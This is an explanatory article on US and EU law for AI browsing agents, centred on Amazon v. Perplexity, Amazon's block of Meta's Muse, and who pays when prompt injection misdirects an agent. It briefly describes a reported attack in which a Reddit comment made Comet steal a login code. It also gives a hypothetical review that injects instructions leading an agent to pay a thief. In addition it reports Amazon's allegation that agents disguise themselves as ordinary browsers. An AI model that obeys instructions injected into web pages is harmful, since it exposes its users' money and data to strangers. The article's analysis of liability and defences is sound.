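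David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already advised designers to restrict what a misled model can do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as ones agents can automate. Paying a plumber is repetitive and well defined, but its risk depends mostly on the agent's access, since the same request could put $480 at stake or everything in the café's account.

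## In law, who is using the account when an agent logs in?

A customer can decide how much authority to give an agent, but the website's operator may not want the agent there at all. Amazon did not want Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, shopping in its customers' accounts, and sued Perplexity in November 2025. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court had to decide for the first time who "accesses" a website under computer-hacking law when an agent browses with the user's login.

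### What Amazon objected to

Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its agent, which the court calls the Assistant, to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the text that identifies software to a website. Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet used Google Chrome's string, so an agent's visit looked like an ordinary customer's.

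In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) accused the company of concealing what its agent was doing and argued that openness about agents reduces the risk to customers' private data. In its lawsuit, Amazon also claimed that Comet made shopping on Amazon worse. It called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports.

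Perplexity replied that people are entitled to shop with their own AI assistants and called the legal threat bullying. According to Yona, in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, it also argued that Amazon cared less about security than about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputes. Amazon could plausibly have both motives. A shop that sells advertising can lose revenue when software browses in place of people, but the security concern also had a basis, because Brave had shown in 2025 that a Reddit comment could make Comet steal a login code.

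### The injunction and its reversal

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

Its best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided in 2016. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), under that case a website can withdraw an outside company's permission to enter even if the site's users have agreed to let the company in.

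On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney applied similar reasoning and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. Chesney found that Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had collected there. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suspended the order about a week later.

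On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously vacated the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, gives the most detailed account of the opinion. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
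2. To access a computer is to enter it, or a particular part of it. The judges took this meaning from *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of 2021.
3. The user's browser entered Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions, which is not entry.
4. The user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could make it a crime for people to use an agent in their own accounts. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because the California law also applies to the person who causes the access.

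The Ninth Circuit judges thought *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the court in that case had assumed that the outside company was accessing Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. The judges did not need to decide whether Perplexity had Amazon's permission, because they found that Perplexity had never accessed Amazon.

The description of Comet came partly from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and several other organizations, including Firefox's maker, Mozilla. EFF praises the ruling for recognizing that users operate the tool. That view matches how logged-in sessions work, since Amazon's server receives only the customer's cookie, sent from the customer's computer.

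The judges found Amazon's evidence of danger unconvincing. HaystackID, a company that manages electronic evidence for lawsuits, reports that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the claimed security risks. The judges assessed only the evidence in this case, so their view does not refute the published attacks on Comet or establish that the browser is safe.

### A narrow and early ruling

The appeals judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims it had presented so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss. The case has not yet gone to trial.

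On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If the disputed statement concerns which computers contact Amazon, it matters a great deal, because the ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon.

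The court expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site, so the product's design matters as much as the user's consent. Claude in Chrome and the Codex extension work inside the user's own browser, as Comet does. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine, which contacts the website directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that contact websites from a remote machine carry a greater legal risk.

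This gives developers an incentive to run agents in the user's everyday browser rather than in a cloud browser. The developer is then less exposed to a hacking claim, but an agent that is tricked can reach more of the user's accounts. Gemini Spark can switch from one browser to the other, so the legal answer to who is accessing the site might change halfway through a task.

### How a website can still keep agents out

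In the Ninth Circuit, a site can no longer rely on the CFAA to exclude an agent that works through the browser of a user with a valid account. It can still use contracts, and the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service.

A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. LinkedIn lost an appeal in 2022 over whether the CFAA covers the automated copying of public profiles. The district court then found that hiQ, the company doing the copying, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. hiQ had itself agreed to LinkedIn's terms, whereas Amazon's most obvious contract is with its shoppers. Amazon may therefore have to show that Perplexity also accepted the terms or wrongfully led customers to break them.

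Amazon could instead act against the customers, by closing their accounts or even suing them. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented in the same post, asks what it means for Perplexity's users. He warns that if courts enforce every site's terms strictly, people who haven't read them could break the law through ordinary browsing, but if courts ignore the terms, a site has little legal support even when it has clearly refused agents.

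A retailer is unlikely to sue many of its own shoppers. Blocking is cheaper, and in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. After Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began showing Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026) first reported this in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

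According to Amazon, Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage. The block shows that a site can sometimes detect an agent that does not identify itself, but it may not work for long. Amazon tried and failed to block Comet by technical means before it sued, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

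Ropes & Gray recommends detecting bots, limiting how fast visitors can make requests, and requiring agents to identify themselves. If the main concern is unwanted purchases, a site can instead require users to authenticate again at checkout, which works even if the site hasn't detected an agent.

### Who bears the loss when a stranger misdirects the agent?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Assistant did what its users asked. Suppose instead that a shopper asks an agent to compare blenders, and an injected instruction in a review makes it send $900 from the shopper's bank account to a thief. The Ninth Circuit's view that the user accesses the site with the help of a tool does not settle who should bear the loss. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including for negligence and similar wrongs. As of December 2026, no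 court appears to have ruled on a loss caused by prompt injection.

The thief is liable but usually impossible to find. Perplexity's defense should not protect a thief who argues that the web page only contained instructions and that the victim's browser accessed the account. The court relied on the user having directed the Assistant, and the victim did not direct the theft. Prosecutors can also charge online theft as wire fraud without proving access to a computer.

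The law of agency covers people who act for others, so it offers limited help with AI agents. If an employee pays the wrong person, the employer may be bound by the payment but can hold the employee responsible. *Delegating to Machines*, a presentation on the legal risks of AI agents, explains that a legal "agent" must be a person and that nobody can sue an AI system. If an AI agent pays the wrong person, the remaining parties who could be held responsible are the shopper, the bank and the developer.

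For a consumer's bank account or debit card in the United States, the starting point is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It protects consumers against a transfer that another person started without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. Congress wrote the act in 1978, with stolen cards in mind, and an injected payment fits three descriptions that lead to different results:

| Description of the payment | Who would bear the loss |
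|---|---|
| The consumer paid, using a tool that went wrong | The consumer |
| The consumer gave someone access to the account, and that person exceeded their authority | The consumer, for any transfers before they told the bank to stop |
| A thief made the payment through the consumer's agent | Mostly the bank, if the consumer reports it promptly |

A bank would prefer the first description, and the Ninth Circuit's phrase "a tool, not a person" would help its case. The bank could also use the second, comparing the agent's developer to a relative who borrowed the card. The official commentary on the act's rules supports the third when a thief has obtained a card or password by fraud. But in a prompt injection the thief never obtains either, because the agent uses the cookie, which stays in the browser.

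The shopper has a good argument against the bank. People who are talked into sending money themselves usually fall outside the act because they chose to pay, but this shopper chose only to compare blenders. The argument is much weaker if the shopper clicked "Approve" on a payment prompt. Yan's participants often clicked carelessly, and a shopper who did the same could lose the money and be refused a refund.

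Credit cards generally give stronger protection, limiting the holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But the Truth in Lending Act doesn't treat a charge as unauthorized if whoever made it had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's own conduct made the authority look real. A card company could argue that a shopper who stored a card for an agent to use gave the agent apparent authority.

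Businesses have less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not cover business accounts like the café owner's. Under the commercial law that US states apply to most business transfers, the customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. A payment from the café's own logged-in session might well pass that procedure.

If an agent sends someone's medical records to a stranger, payment law is irrelevant and no refund can undo the disclosure. The victim would mainly pursue the developer, and a negligence claim would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer could argue that nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, but the victim could respond that the developer should therefore have limited what the agent could reach. Consumer software contracts also commonly cap what the company will pay, sometimes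 at little more than the price of the subscription.

A class action filed against Perplexity in November 2026 could test part of a developer's responsibility to its users. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that the case concerns whether a Comet setting that controls access to browsing history works. Failing to honor a privacy setting is easier to prove than failing to stop a stranger's attack, so a victory for the users would not settle who pays when an attacker's injected instructions make an agent act.

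A revised EU Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier by treating software as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person whose agent destroyed their family photographs could then seek compensation without proving that the developer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a person could not use it to recover a stolen $900.

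Whichever rule applies, the person making the claim will need to show what the agent read before it acted, which the bank's log will not include. The injected text and the agent's steps may exist only on the developer's servers, and HaystackID warns that a user's duty to preserve evidence does not stop the developer from deleting its logs on schedule. A user who finds a payment they did not request should therefore call the bank, export the chat, and ask the developer in writing to keep its remaining records.
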